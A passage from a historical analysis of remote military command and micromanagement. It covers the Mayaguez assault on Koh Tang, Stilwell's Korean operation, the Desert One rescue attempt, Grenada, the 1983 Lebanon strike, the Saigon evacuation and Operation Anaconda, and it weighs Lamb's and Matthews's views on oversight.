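But by the fourth meeting, on the afternoon of 14 May, the CIA director, William Colby, was telling Ford that the Cambodians had apparently landed at least some of the crew at Kompong Som. The discussion still centred on the island of Koh Tang. The Defense Department's paper on the president's options, written before anyone sighted the fishing boat, assumed that the crew was either on the ship or on the island. Hughes found no evidence that anyone updated it.

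This is close to Hill and Niemi's distinction between awareness and understanding. The chain of command had passed a pilot's observation to the president within hours, but the plan stayed the same.

Ford's advisers may also have cared about more than finding the crew. Lamb says all the main decision-makers wanted a swift and forceful response to deter North Korea, which they thought might see the retreat from Vietnam as weakness. An attack on Koh Tang could serve that purpose even if the sailors were somewhere else. Hughes thinks the advisers' strong focus on recovering the ship may explain why they paid so little attention to where the sailors were.

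There were also signs that the Khmer Rouge might give way. On 14 May the American embassy in Tehran reported that Chinese diplomats there expected the *Mayaguez* to be released soon. Hughes finds that the NSC never discussed this. Lamb suspects that Kissinger, who pressed hardest for force, knew about the message and kept it from his colleagues. If Lamb is right, better communications would not have helped, because one of the president's own advisers was withholding the information.

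### Three estimates of the defenders

American intelligence produced three estimates of the enemy force on Koh Tang, and the assault commander worked from the worst of them.

| Estimate | Soldiers on the island | Heavy weapons | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Command's intelligence centre, first estimate | 10 to 20 | None | Commanders in the field |
| The same centre, 13 May | 100 | Recoilless rifles, machine guns, rocket launchers | Available to the NSC |
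| Defense Intelligence Agency, 12 May | 150 to 200 | The same types, plus 82 mm mortars | Never reached the assault commander |

At Utapao, the Marines' commander was told to expect 18 to 20 irregular fighters and their families, fewer than a hundred people in all. Hughes considers the Defense Intelligence Agency's higher estimate almost perfect, though the Department of War, in another account of the battle, puts the defenders at about a hundred. Even by that lower count, the Marines met about five times as many fighters as they expected, and they expected no heavy weapons.

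President Ford had a more accurate estimate of the number of defenders on the island than the men who were about to land there. On 13 May he asked Colby whether they could "figure with 100" defenders, and Colby said yes. Colby reasoned that the Khmer Rouge had only just taken power and had probably not had time to send more men. At the CIA's morning meeting the next day, someone asked for a full update on Cambodian forces, but Colby's briefing to the president that afternoon dealt mainly with Kompong Som and added little about the island.

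Superiors who supervise an operation closely are supposed to have a wider view than their subordinates, and in this case they did. But nobody at the White House or the Pentagon seems to have asked whether the Marines were using the same estimate. Asking would have taken a few minutes and might have led them to change the landing zones, send more troops or postpone the attack.

### Bringing the attack forward

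The Defense Department's paper had leaned towards waiting until at least the morning of 16 May, partly to give diplomacy more time. By then the *Coral Sea* would also be within miles of the island, and helicopters could fly from its deck instead of covering the 190 nautical miles from Utapao, which took an hour and a half.

Schlesinger first defended this timetable, telling the NSC that "we need the morning of the 16th for a coordinated assault". Kissinger proposed the 15th, and Schlesinger objected that the carrier would not be there. But Colby and others also wanted to move faster, and Schlesinger gave in. By the next meeting, General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was committed to the earlier date.

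The Marines lost a day of planning as a result. They also had less air support for the landing, and each helicopter that dropped off its troops would have to fly for about three hours to fetch more. Most of the Marines had never been in combat.

### The battle on Koh Tang

Soon after dawn on 15 May, eight Air Force helicopters carrying about 170 Marines approached the island. The Cambodians opened fire from prepared positions. They shot down three of the helicopters and damaged the other five so badly that they could not fly again that day. The plan had been to land everyone within ten minutes, but it took seventeen attempts over three hours to put 131 Marines ashore, in separate groups that could not easily help one another.

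Aircraft covered the *Mayaguez* with tear gas, and the *Holt* tied up alongside. At 7.25 a second group of Marines, wearing gas masks, climbed aboard and found nobody.

The Cambodians had already decided to let the sailors go. Around the time of the landings, American monitors picked up a radio broadcast in which a Cambodian minister promised to release the ship. He left the crew's fate unclear, so Ford had only a weak reason to stop. At about ten o'clock, the destroyer *Wilson* met a fishing boat with the whole crew aboard.

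The Marines on the island were still surrounded. About a hundred more landed around noon, and soon afterwards the force received word to prepare to leave. Navy guns, Air Force jets and the few helicopters that could still fly got the Marines off the island that evening. Fifteen Americans had died in the assault and 49 were wounded. Three Marines were missing, which their comrades discovered only at a headcount after the evacuation. Wetterhahn argues, convincingly in Hughes's view, that the three survived the battle and that the Khmer Rouge later captured and executed them.

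Hughes concludes that the Cambodians released the crew in spite of the assault on the island. He thinks the American aircraft and the loss of several patrol boats may have frightened them into it. If so, a landing planned for 16 May would have been unnecessary, because the crew would have been free the day before. Ford could not have known that, though he had been told that some of the crew were no longer on the island.

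### The charges against Washington

Besides Wetterhahn, the main critics are Robert Mahoney, who wrote a history of the incident, and Vice Admiral George Steele, then commander of the Navy's Seventh Fleet. Between them, they object to the choice of units, the handling of reconnaissance flights, the timing, the airstrikes on the mainland, and the recall of the second wave of Marines. Lamb examines these complaints in his book and concludes that the tangible cases of harmful micromanagement came from military headquarters. He thinks too little questioning of the assault plan did more damage.

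Steele thought it ridiculous to use Air Force policemen and Air Force helicopters as an assault force when his fleet was on its way with plenty of troops. But the idea of using the policemen came from Burns's headquarters in Thailand, so it is poor evidence of presidential meddling. Washington was indirectly responsible, because Ford and his advisers wanted to act within days and commanders therefore had to use whoever could get there first.

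On 12 May, three days before the attack, the Defense Intelligence Agency had a good estimate of what the Marines would face, but no one sent it to them, which was neglect rather than micromanagement. Better reconnaissance might also have helped, but the Marines would have gained more from the estimate than from another flight over the island.

The charge about timing is much stronger. Steele said he had begged for another day or two so that he would not have to commit his forces piecemeal, and the Defense Department's own paper supports him. The date of the rescue was partly a strategic decision that a president could reasonably make, because delay might have let the Cambodians move the crew inland or put them on trial. But the date also determined where the helicopters would fly from and how much air support the Marines would have. Kissinger and Colby pushed for speed without knowing its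 tactical drawbacks as well as Steele did. Schlesinger and Jones were in a position to explain those drawbacks, but they stopped resisting.

Ford also ordered the *Coral Sea* to send its aircraft against targets on the Cambodian mainland. He wanted to punish the Khmer Rouge for political reasons and to stop them from reinforcing the island. But the Marines on Koh Tang needed the same aircraft. According to Lamb, the Pentagon cut the mainland strikes short so that the carrier could support the Marines, and this reduced their casualties. Lamb says Ford dismissed Schlesinger for his apparent insubordination, though they had also quarrelled over defence spending and policy towards the Soviet Union.

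The second wave is the clearest example of a remote headquarters interfering in the battle. Once the crew was safe, Washington ordered an end to offensive operations, and the helicopters bringing reinforcements turned back towards Thailand. They resumed their flight to the island only after Lieutenant Colonel Randall Austin, who commanded the Marines there, insisted that he still needed the men. Ford was entitled to stop an attack that no longer had a purpose. The mistake was applying his general order to the helicopters carrying reinforcements, when the Marines needed more men just to hold out until they could leave.

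### Did the commander turn off his radios?

Singer tells a more colourful story, in which the commander on the scene received so much unwanted advice from Washington that he eventually turned off his radios.

He does not name the commander, and it is hard to find anyone who fits. Austin and his men depended on radio to call in aircraft and naval guns, and later to arrange their escape. Burns was in Thailand coordinating helicopters, jets and ships, which he could not have done without radio contact. No such episode appears in Hughes's account or in the Department of War's report of Lamb's talk. The story is probably untrue, or at best a garbled version of a smaller incident.

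The best-documented resistance to the White House took place in the Pentagon, where Schlesinger and his officials did not fully carry out the president's orders. Every order to the pilots had to pass through several headquarters, and any of them could delay or soften it.

### Too much control or too little

Lamb's main criticism of the operation is that superiors and subordinates relied on assumptions they never checked. Senior commanders assumed their subordinates would arrange air support for the landing, but the subordinates did not. The subordinates wrongly assumed they had the same intelligence as their superiors. In the Department of War's account of his talk, Lamb says that questioning the commander's intentions would quickly have exposed both errors. He offers this as a warning about mission command, which he supports but thinks still requires adequate oversight.

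The three intelligence estimates and the shortage of troops support him. Marine doctrine called for three attackers for every defender in an assault on prepared positions. Lamb counts 270 Marines, of whom about a hundred went to the ship. That left about 170 for the island, roughly one for each of the 150 to 200 defenders. Anyone who had compared the doctrine with the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate would have seen the problem.

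Lamb deserves credit for blaming the military so freely in a book published by the Joint Chiefs' own history office. Hughes, a naval reservist, is harder on the politicians and thinks errors by "strategic leadership" mattered much more than tactical errors. But he mostly complains that Ford's advisers failed to weigh the risks and did not discuss what they knew, which is also a complaint about too little questioning.

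Lamb's defence of the White House is less convincing in the case of the fishing boat. He looks for tangible harm, and the order to sink boats did not harm the crew, because a pilot and several officials held back from carrying it out. Had they obeyed promptly, the president's order would probably have killed the people he was trying to rescue, and the *Mayaguez* would be the worst case of micromanagement on record. Lamb himself praises Schlesinger for resisting, which is hard to reconcile with treating the White House's control of the operation as harmless.

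A headquarters in Thailand or Hawaii was, like the White House, far from the beach. It could misjudge Austin's position just as badly, and it had more opportunities to do so because it handled more of the details. Showing that the worst interference came from generals rather than civilians therefore doesn't help much with the wider question of remote command.

Many questions from Washington would also have taken up time that Austin badly needed. He had only hours to plan at Utapao, and every level of command had a reason to hurry. Only a few questions would have been useful, and most of them were for Burns or Jones to ask: how many defenders the Marines expected, who was arranging their air support, and why they were landing on an island that the crew had apparently left.

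Trouble arose partly because nobody near the island had firm control of all the forces. Air strikes and naval gunfire were poorly coordinated, and the services had little practice working together. Lamb says this experience contributed to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which gave regional commanders direct authority over all the American forces in their areas. The law strengthened a level of command well below the president but far above a battalion commander on the ground.

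## Commanders who cut or managed the link to Washington, 1976 to 1983

Fifteen months after the *Mayaguez* incident, General Richard Stilwell was about to send troops into the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. He expected the White House to start giving them orders, so he arranged for its calls to go no further than his own headquarters. In Grenada in 1983, Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf instead sent Washington a steady flow of reports so that nobody there would feel the need to take over.

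### Cutting down a tree in Korea

Stilwell led the United Nations Command, the American-led force in South Korea. In August 1976 he had a party sent into the demilitarized zone to trim a poplar that blocked the view between two checkpoints. North Korean soldiers attacked them and clubbed two American officers to death. Stilwell's staff then planned to send in about a battalion to remove the whole tree, with many more troops standing ready. President Ford and the defence secretary accepted the plan but were nervous. Ford was in the middle of an election campaign against Jimmy Carter, who wanted to bring American ground troops home from Korea.

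The main source for what Stilwell did next is the memoirs of his chief of staff, Major General John Singlaub. *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions* (Matthews, 1998), a study for the Army War College, retells the story. Stilwell told Singlaub to make sure the secure telephone line from the Pentagon ended in his own war room. Singlaub then ordered the communications officer, a colonel, not to let any higher headquarters speak directly to the corps, the division or the task force. If anyone asked, the colonel could claim the equipment at the two ends was incompatible.

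Less than half an hour later, the Pentagon asked for a line to the task force commander. Then someone in Washington wanted to ask him how old the tree was. The lieutenant general in charge of the military's worldwide communications personally called to demand a connection. The civilian engineer who had designed the secure telephone system followed with advice on joining the supposedly incompatible channels, but the colonel put him off as he had the others.

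At about four in the morning on 21 August, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, walked into the war room and tried to pull the telephone out of Stilwell's hand. He explained that the president had asked him to act as his personal representative. Stilwell held on, then offered to relay any questions the president might have. The task force cut down the tree and withdrew, and the North Koreans did not resist.

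Stilwell only prevented the president from talking directly to the officer beside the tree. The president could still reach Stilwell, who could reach the task force. The one question that Singlaub recorded suggests that the officer missed little. But Lamb notes in his book on the *Mayaguez* that Singlaub thought war as likely as not. If Singlaub was right, Ford had an excellent reason to want to be able to stop the operation at a moment's notice. Stilwell was on the telephone to the task force commander and could have passed on an order to stop within seconds. The invented technical fault is harder to defend, because it gave Washington a false idea of which links it could use in an emergency.

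Singlaub's memoirs call for some caution, because they also describe Henry Kissinger's voice breaking in on pilots over the *Mayaguez*, which Matthews found never happened. His account of Korea is at least firsthand, since he was describing his own war room.

Matthews rejected another popular story, set in Beirut two months before the Korean operation. In it, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, uses a microphone in the Pentagon to steer a Navy launch into the harbour to pick up American civilians, until a major who knows the harbour shouts that he is sending it into danger. The colonel in charge of communications that day said he was asked for a link to the launch but could reach only the fleet's flagship, and Rumsfeld's deputy used that connection to chat with the admiral about the weather. Although nobody in Washington steered the launch, the request for a link makes Stilwell's fears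 seem reasonable.

Matthews admires Stilwell's nerve but warns other officers not to copy him. He thinks such tricks damage discipline and eventually backfire on the people who use them. He would prefer an open agreement that calls from the White House go no further than the theatre commander. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, obtained one before the Gulf War of 1991, and it caused few apparent problems. Such an agreement protects junior commanders as well as Stilwell's method did, without requiring officers to lie to their superiors.

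### Who called off the Iran rescue

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On 24 April 1980 a rescue force flew to a remote refuelling site in Iran known as Desert One. It needed six working helicopters to continue but had only five.

The on-scene commander called off the mission. The news went up the chain of command to President Carter, who accepted the decision. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a refuelling aircraft, and the fire killed five Air Force men and three Marines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* (1999).

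Carter had a link to the operation and much to lose if it failed, but he left the decision to the men on the scene, who could count the helicopters. A panel of generals and admirals later investigated the disaster for the Joint Chiefs. Matthews reports that they called the command arrangements between the president and the task force commander "ideal" and criticized the military's own planning, coordination and training. Their finding is credible because senior officers would have had good reason to blame the White House if it had interfered.

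### Metcalf's reports from Grenada

On 25 October 1983 American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada, where a coup had removed the Marxist leader, Maurice Bishop, on 12 October. Cole's official history, *Urgent Fury*, dates the end of combat to 2 November. Metcalf commanded the operation. According to Lamb, he deliberately kept information flowing up the chain to Washington to preserve his freedom to decide. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later stressed that "the SecDef and the President did not interfere" while the military carried out its plans.

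Metcalf's method makes sense if presidents interfere mostly because they are anxious. *“Micromanagement” and Military Operational Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this anxiety as a principal-agent problem. A president who trusts others to carry out his policy loses much of his control over it, and most White Houses eventually find this frustrating. Regular reports ease the anxiety without handing the president any decisions. They may also save time, since a staff can write a report when it suits them, whereas General Simpson in the Crimea had to answer each telegram as it came.

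It is hard to say whether the reports protected Metcalf. Nobody in Washington interfered, but President Ronald Reagan and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, might have left him alone anyway. Vessey's remark also covers only those two men, not his own staff or the headquarters in between.

Metcalf's freedom did not make the invasion run smoothly. According to History News Network, the military threw the plan together at the last minute, with poor intelligence and confusing lines of command. Metcalf and his staff had no experience of ground operations, and the Army general sent to advise him, Norman Schwarzkopf, had no authority over the ground troops. The Army's Rangers landed late and in the wrong order, a team of Navy commandos was trapped at the governor general's residence, and Navy jets attacked an American brigade headquarters. Washington could not have learned from the flagship's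 reports about problems that Metcalf himself had missed. A superior would have had to ask about them before the landing, for example by asking who would control the jets.

In a blog post, the political scientist Stephen Saideman (2017) separates how much discretion people on the ground have from how closely anyone watches them. Micromanagement is most intense when they can decide nothing and someone watches every move. If they can decide almost everything and nobody pays attention, their superiors have abdicated control. Metcalf wanted wide discretion and invited Washington to watch, while Stilwell thought the watching itself was a danger, at least for his task force.

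### The early launch over Lebanon

Six weeks after the invasion of Grenada, another admiral kept his superiors informed, but it did not help him. American Marines were in Beirut as peacekeepers, and a truck bomb had killed 241 Americans at their barracks on 23 October. On 3 December gunners in Syrian-held territory fired on two Navy reconnaissance jets, and Reagan authorized an air strike in response. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080* (2024), an official Navy history, finds that Reagan did not dictate the timing of the strike.

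Rear Admiral Jerry Tuttle, who commanded the aircraft carriers off Lebanon, assumed the timing was up to him. He planned to launch at 11.00 and hit the targets half an hour later. At 5.30 his staff woke him with an order to launch at 6.30. Tuttle argued for his own schedule and got one extra hour.

The change ruined the plan in several ways:

- **Bombs.** Almost none of the aircraft carried the right load. Ten bombers from the carrier *John F. Kennedy* together dropped little more than one of them could have carried.
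- **Light.** The pilots had to find small targets in shadow and mist with the sun in their eyes. The Syrian gunners had the sun behind them and could see the aircraft against a darker sky.
- **Surprise.** Tuttle had no time to deceive the Soviet ship that was watching his carriers, and the Syrians probably had at least half an hour's warning.

The Syrians shot down two of the 28 attacking aircraft. Lieutenant Mark Lange bled to death after they found him, and they captured his bombardier, Lieutenant Robert Goodman. Commander Edward Andrews ejected over the sea and survived, but his empty jet turned back and crashed into a house, injuring or killing seven or eight civilians. Syria admitted to two dead and ten wounded.

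Syrian fire might still have brought down aircraft if they had launched later. It was intense, and Andrews's jet reportedly could not release the flares that draw missiles away. But the bombers would at least have carried proper loads, and their crews would have known what they were looking for.

Nobody has established who chose the early hour. Naval History and Heritage Command blames an arbitrary decision by an unidentified "higher authority" and thinks someone also miscalculated the time difference with Lebanon. James Lyons, then the Navy's operations deputy in Washington, gives a more specific account in Townhall's *The Fog of War* (2018). He writes that Tuttle had sent his plan, including the launch time, up the chain at 3.30 that morning. After the new order arrived, Tuttle repeatedly asked for a two-hour delay, calling, among others, General Richard Lawson, the deputy head of US European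 Command in Stuttgart.

Years later, Lyons asked Lawson over lunch why he had refused. "The Chairman's Office would not let me," Lawson replied. Lyons thinks the reason was a casual remark by Vessey, who was leaving on a trip after the Joint Chiefs' last meeting before the strike. Vessey told the director of his staff, Lieutenant General Jack Merritt, that when he arrived he would like to hear how the strike had gone. Lyons thinks Merritt concluded that only a dawn strike would produce an answer in time. Lawson said no other explanation made sense.

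This theory is a guess, and neither man seems to have asked Merritt about it. Lyons wrote 35 years later to clear the Navy's name, and he gets the date of the barracks bombing wrong. He also says Tuttle gained only thirty minutes, compared with an hour in the official history. Lawson had a reason to blame someone above him, but he was the one who had to refuse Tuttle, and his remark is the best evidence there is. The chairman's office probably blocked the delay, and there is no good evidence that Reagan or Weinberger chose the timing.

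The decision to attack at dawn was over-centralized, whoever made it. Tuttle knew how long his crews needed to load the aircraft and where the sun would be, and no one has given a military or political reason for that timing.

The same chain of command had also supervised too little before the barracks bombing in October. In *Operational Chain of Command*, the official commission traced authority from the president down through European Command and the Sixth Fleet to the Marines ashore, and found a lack of effective supervision. Senior officers had not looked closely enough at how the Marines were protecting themselves, yet in December somebody in or above European Command overruled an admiral about his own flight deck.

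### Lamb's case that micromanagement is largely a myth

Lamb argues in his 2020 paper that writers and officers have grossly exaggerated civilian micromanagement. In his view, a lack of oversight explains the poor strategic results of American military operations better than meddling does.

Some of Lamb's cases are operations that succeeded on the battlefield but went badly afterwards. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 without planning properly for what would follow. General Max Thurman, who had overseen the invasion, warned the planners of the Gulf War not to repeat the mistake, but they did. Lamb thinks the United States again failed to get a satisfactory strategic outcome.

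Lamb also says that two well-known failures are wrongly remembered as warnings against meddling, when both were clear cases of too little oversight. In the Iran-Contra affair of the mid-1980s, members of Reagan's White House staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In Somalia in 1993, American soldiers who had gone to help with famine relief ended up fighting a warlord's militia in the capital.

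The rest of Lamb's argument doesn't depend on history. Many officers would like civilians to set broad goals and leave the military to supervise operations. Lamb thinks this division cannot work, because only a president can make government departments cooperate or settle their disputes about strategy. He gives examples of leaders who strongly condemned micromanagement but still practised it when they had to. He also thinks the myth is harmful because it discourages presidents from supervising the wars they start.

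He is persuasive about Panama and the Gulf, but two of his choices favor his side of the comparison. He judges by strategic results, which a botched air strike or a bad landing rarely changes, however many people it kills. He also concentrates on micromanagement by civilians, so the Lebanon strike hardly counts against his argument, although it is as clear a case of harmful micromanagement as any in these years.

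### Matthews's reply

The best reply to Lamb's paper is in a study Matthews wrote 22 years earlier. He found that many of the most colourful stories of interference had little basis in fact, but he thought the true ones were bad enough.

His most powerful example is the evacuation of Saigon, the South Vietnamese capital, on 29 and 30 April 1975. Kissinger directed it from the White House in the president's name, and he specified how many helicopters could fly and whom they could carry. One message authorized 19 helicopters "and no more". Early on the 30th, an order limited further flights to Americans. In the embassy grounds, 420 people whom the Americans had promised to rescue were still waiting. Six more flights would have taken them all, and the helicopters were available. The officers organizing the evacuation protested to the point of defiance, but nobody with authority over the Marine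 helicopters would disobey the president, and the aircraft left without the refugees.

Kissinger said he learned about the 420 from a television documentary twenty years later. He said that if he had known how few they were, Washington would almost certainly have sent for them. Matthews believes him. The embassy had kept reporting about 2,000 people waiting, however many had already left, so from Washington the crowd probably looked endless. But Matthews thinks bad information is a poor excuse, because Kissinger chose to make decisions that depended on it when there were reliable officers in the courtyard. In his view, the professional on the scene will always be better placed to direct a military action than a politician on the other side of the world, however good the technology becomes.

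Lamb could answer that Kissinger needed to ask more questions, and one more question might have saved those people. But Kissinger would have passed Lamb's own test for stepping in, since he surely believed he saw the larger picture. He had a wider view of the war than any captain, but he didn't have the one number that mattered. He could have set a time for the last flight and let the officers on the spot fill the helicopters until then.

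But Matthews's rule is too sweeping, as his treatment of Somalia shows. In 1993 the commander of the American quick reaction force there asked for armour. Powell endorsed a reduced request for four tanks and 14 armoured fighting vehicles, but the defence secretary, Les Aspin, turned it down. Soon afterwards 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. Matthews says Aspin was wrong to decide the matter at all, but by Matthews's own account no officer in the chain had the authority to send the vehicles. The decision was therefore Aspin's, and he made it badly. Closer oversight might have led him either to send the tanks or to stop the hunt for the warlord, and on this case Lamb has the better argument.

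Lamb and Matthews agree on more than their titles suggest. Lamb praises a War College study that, like Matthews, advises officers not to exaggerate civilian interference, not to mistake requests for information for attempts at control, and to work with civilians on plans. Matthews also reminds officers that the generation who complained about the White House had stacked command helicopters over small fights in Vietnam.

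Even harmless questions can block other calls, however. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, General Clyde Eddleman, who commanded the US Army in Europe, tried to telephone his subordinate in the city. The operator told him that President John F. Kennedy was on the line. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the supreme allied commander in Europe were waiting their turn.

Matthews sides with the president in one famous case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The Navy had a fixed procedure for any ship that refused to stop, which began with a shot across the bow, then one into the rudder. Kennedy wanted the option to let a ship through, or to move the blockade line back, to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to think. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked Admiral George Anderson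 exactly what would happen at the first interception, Anderson waved the Navy's regulations at him and told him to go back to his office.

Matthews respects Anderson's courage but thinks Anderson lost control of the blockade by failing to show that he understood its purpose. Matthews argues that officers who want freedom to act must first convince politicians that they understand the political aim. Kennedy feared that a shot at one ship could lead to nuclear war, and the danger was greater than he knew. At the height of the crisis, the Soviet Union had 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba, while the CIA was reporting none.

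## Operation Anaconda, 2002: many headquarters watching one battle

Kissinger relied on other people's reports to picture the crowd in the embassy grounds when he directed the evacuation of Saigon. By 1999 senior officers could watch parts of a war on a screen. That spring NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to force its troops out of the province of Kosovo. The alliance's supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, held a daily video conference with his air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short. Short recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Short's View of the Air Campaign* that Clark told him every day that the first priority was the Serbian army in Kosovo. Short says in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that the right target was Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, and the elite around him. Snodgrass (2012), in *From Fog to Friction*, reports that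 Clark bypassed both Short and the admiral between them, and even matched weapons to particular targets. Clark explained that he would have to answer for the operation's success or failure.

Clark was entitled to decide which enemy to attack, because that was a strategic question, but choosing the weapon for each target was micromanagement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wesley Clark's War*, he thought the way to influence Milosevic was to hit his army, which was driving civilians from their homes. It is unclear how much damage the bombing did. NATO's final count was 93 Serbian tanks hit, 26 of them total losses, but NDU Press (2019) notes a widespread belief that the real figure was closer to the 13 that the Serbian commander admitted.

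Officers at the air headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, could also watch live video from the Predator, then a small unarmed drone. They had no way to send a tank's exact position to a pilot, so they tried to guide him to it by describing the terrain and buildings. This frustrated everyone, according to the preface of Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011). The problem came more from the lack of a technical link than from a general's meddling, and within weeks the Air Force ordered a target-marking laser for the drone.

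### One valley, several chains of command

In March 2002 American troops attacked Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Khot, a valley about five miles long in eastern Afghanistan. *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan* (Kugler 2007) describes the plan as a hammer and an anvil. About 400 Afghan allies would drive into the valley while helicopters landed American infantry on its eastern side to block the mountain passes. The planners expected 200 to 300 lightly armed men who would probably try to escape. There were perhaps 700 to 1,000, and most of them were waiting on the heights with mortars and heavy machine guns.

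Several headquarters watched the battle on Predator video, and the officer closest to its worst fight, on a mountain called Takur Ghar, did not.

| Headquarters | Where it was | Role | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Washington | Above all the others | Yes |
| Central Command (General Tommy Franks) | Tampa, Florida | All American forces in the region | Yes |
| Special operations task force | Masirah Island, Oman | Reconnaissance teams and Rangers | Yes |
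| 10th Mountain Division (Major General Franklin Hagenbeck) | Bagram, Afghanistan | Most of the American ground troops | Yes |
| Task Force SEAL | Bagram | Parent unit of the Navy SEAL teams | Yes |
| Reconnaissance commander | A vehicle within sight of Takur Ghar | The teams on the mountains | No |

Hagenbeck answered to a land headquarters in Kuwait. He could not order air strikes himself and had to request them from a separate air headquarters in the Persian Gulf, which approved or refused them. He commanded neither the Afghans nor the special operations task force, which answered directly to Franks. So the lowest-ranking officer with authority over every American unit in the valley was Franks, in Florida. He held that authority under the Goldwater-Nichols Act, but nobody had passed it on to one general in Afghanistan.

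Much went wrong on 2 March, the first day, that distant viewers did not cause. Bombers were supposed to hit 13 targets before the landings but stopped about halfway through after someone, possibly in a special operations unit, radioed that friendly troops were in danger. The crew of an AC-130, a ground-attack plane, mistook part of the Afghan column for the enemy and killed an American and two Afghans. The rest of the column came under mortar fire, got little air support and turned back, leaving the infantry to fight alone. The air headquarters had officially learned of the operation only ten days earlier and was not ready for so many urgent requests.

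Poor intelligence and divided command explain most of this. The Americans recovered by calling in far more air strikes than they had planned, and after about a week of hard fighting they controlled the valley. Eight Americans died in the operation, seven of them on Takur Ghar.

### The calls to Hagenbeck's staff

According to a news report from that month, reproduced in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002), American headquarters had never before been able to watch a long battle live. Hagenbeck found the effect "disruptive". Singer quotes his complaint that officers as far away as Florida and Washington thought they could now "get involved in the battle". People on higher staffs called his staff to ask for information and offer suggestions. Some wanted details for their general's morning briefing because they expected him to ask.

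Hagenbeck describes questions and suggestions but mentions no orders. His staff could in theory ignore a suggestion from Florida, although few officers would ignore a superior who might affect their careers. The calls mainly took up time, which his staff could hardly spare. Much of the division was in the Balkans and the Sinai, so Hagenbeck had gone to Afghanistan with half his normal headquarters and neither of his deputies. He had filled some of the gaps with officers new to the division. However, nobody seems to have counted the calls or traced a death to one of them.

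Singer quotes a different concern from Major Louis Bello, who coordinated the division's supporting fire. Bello warned that video tends to "seduce" commanders into concentrating on what they can see, while more important things are often happening elsewhere. This would affect a general in Bagram as much as one in Tampa.

The soldiers in the 2002 news report were harsher, saying the live video gave them little useful information, sometimes distracted them, and encouraged higher staffs to micromanage. But Army Central Command's assessment team ranked drones among the most important sources of intelligence in Afghanistan, because they let commanders see the battlefield as events happened. Both may be right, since video that is valuable to a headquarters may be of little use to the soldiers on the ground.

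An officer told Snodgrass that Predator video had become such a distraction during the earlier Kosovo war that the Pentagon shut it off everywhere except the watch floor, where duty officers follow events. Anyone who really needed the video could still get it, but had to make an effort.

### How the team came to land on the summit

Takur Ghar, a snow-covered mountain more than 10,000 feet high, overlooks the southern end of the valley. Hagenbeck wanted an observation post there, and the special operations task force agreed to provide it. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) gives the fullest account of what followed. Milani, an Army officer, investigated the fight for the military and climbed the mountain with the team's leader three weeks afterwards.

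The team had six SEALs and an Air Force controller, Technical Sergeant John Chapman. They planned to land lower down and climb for four hours in the dark. An air strike and engine trouble used up much of the night, so the leader asked for a day's delay. He radioed the request to Task Force SEAL, his parent unit, instead of the reconnaissance commander who was in charge of the mission. Task Force SEAL reminded him how important the post was to the operation, but neither approved nor refused the delay.

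The leader and the aircrew then decided to land on the summit, although a reconnaissance team should never fly straight to its observation post. They relied on aerial photographs and a gunship crew who had scanned the summit and reported it secure. But the enemy had bunkers and a heavy machine gun there, under trees and three feet of snow. The commanders who might have objected did not hear about the new landing site.

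This was a failure of oversight. If the reconnaissance commander had asked one question, the team might have gone back to its original plan. Other teams that ran into the enemy during Anaconda either got away or won. Copeland (2021) emphasizes the terrain more, which helped the defenders hide and left few places to land.

At about three in the morning on 4 March, a rocket hit the helicopter as it touched down. The pilot pulled away, and Petty Officer Neil Roberts slipped on spilt oil and fell out. The damaged helicopter came down about seven kilometres away.

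### Control of the rescue moves to Oman

The reconnaissance commander had no video, but he knew the area well, his radios worked, and he could see the mountain. He quickly concluded that Roberts was the only American on the summit. He wanted the gunship to fire on parts of the summit so that Roberts could break away, after which the rest of the team would land to collect him. The gunship crew would not fire, because they could not tell who was near Roberts.

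Early in the fight, the special operations commander ordered him to hand over control to the staff in Oman, more than a thousand miles away. The staff could call on aircraft and other forces more easily, but Milani finds that the main reason was the Predator video. The commander believed it gave his staff a better view of the battle than the man beside the mountain had. But the first pictures of the summit arrived almost an hour and a half after Roberts fell, at about the time he probably died.

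The team leader and the pilots of a second helicopter, rather than the staff in Oman, made some of the decisions that followed. They planned to fly back to the summit because climbing from below would have taken three or four hours. The team landed just before five. Enemy fire hit Chapman and wounded two SEALs. Believing that Chapman was dead, the team retreated down the mountain without its long-range radio, which was in his rucksack.

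Two more helicopters were now bringing a rescue force of Army Rangers. The staff in Oman told them to land somewhere safer, away from the summit. It was the right decision, but the order travelled by unreliable satellite radio and through several relays, and the crews either misunderstood it or never received it. At about 6.15, as the sun came up, the first helicopter flew to the spot where the enemy had already shot at two others. A rocket brought it down, and four men died almost at once while the staff in Oman watched.

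Milani is sure that the reconnaissance commander would have insisted on a different landing place. The commander could have told the crew over a line-of-sight radio, which has a shorter range than a satellite radio but is more reliable. The order may also have been unclear, since the staff realized after the crash that they needed to give the second helicopter clearer instructions. That helicopter landed its Rangers 800 metres away and 2,000 feet below the summit. They climbed for more than two hours, joined the survivors and captured the bunkers.

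The transfer of control was therefore over-centralization, even though the distant staff made the right decision. They had poor means of communicating it, and the man they took over from would very probably have made the same decision and had a better chance of communicating it. At a review that May, the special operations commander accepted that leaving that man in control would probably have been better.

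The same drones also helped the men on the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Phantom of Takur Ghar*, the survivors beside the wreck contacted a Predator crew, who became an unplanned source of close air support. Contact with a distant crew worked well when the men under fire could use it to ask for what they needed.

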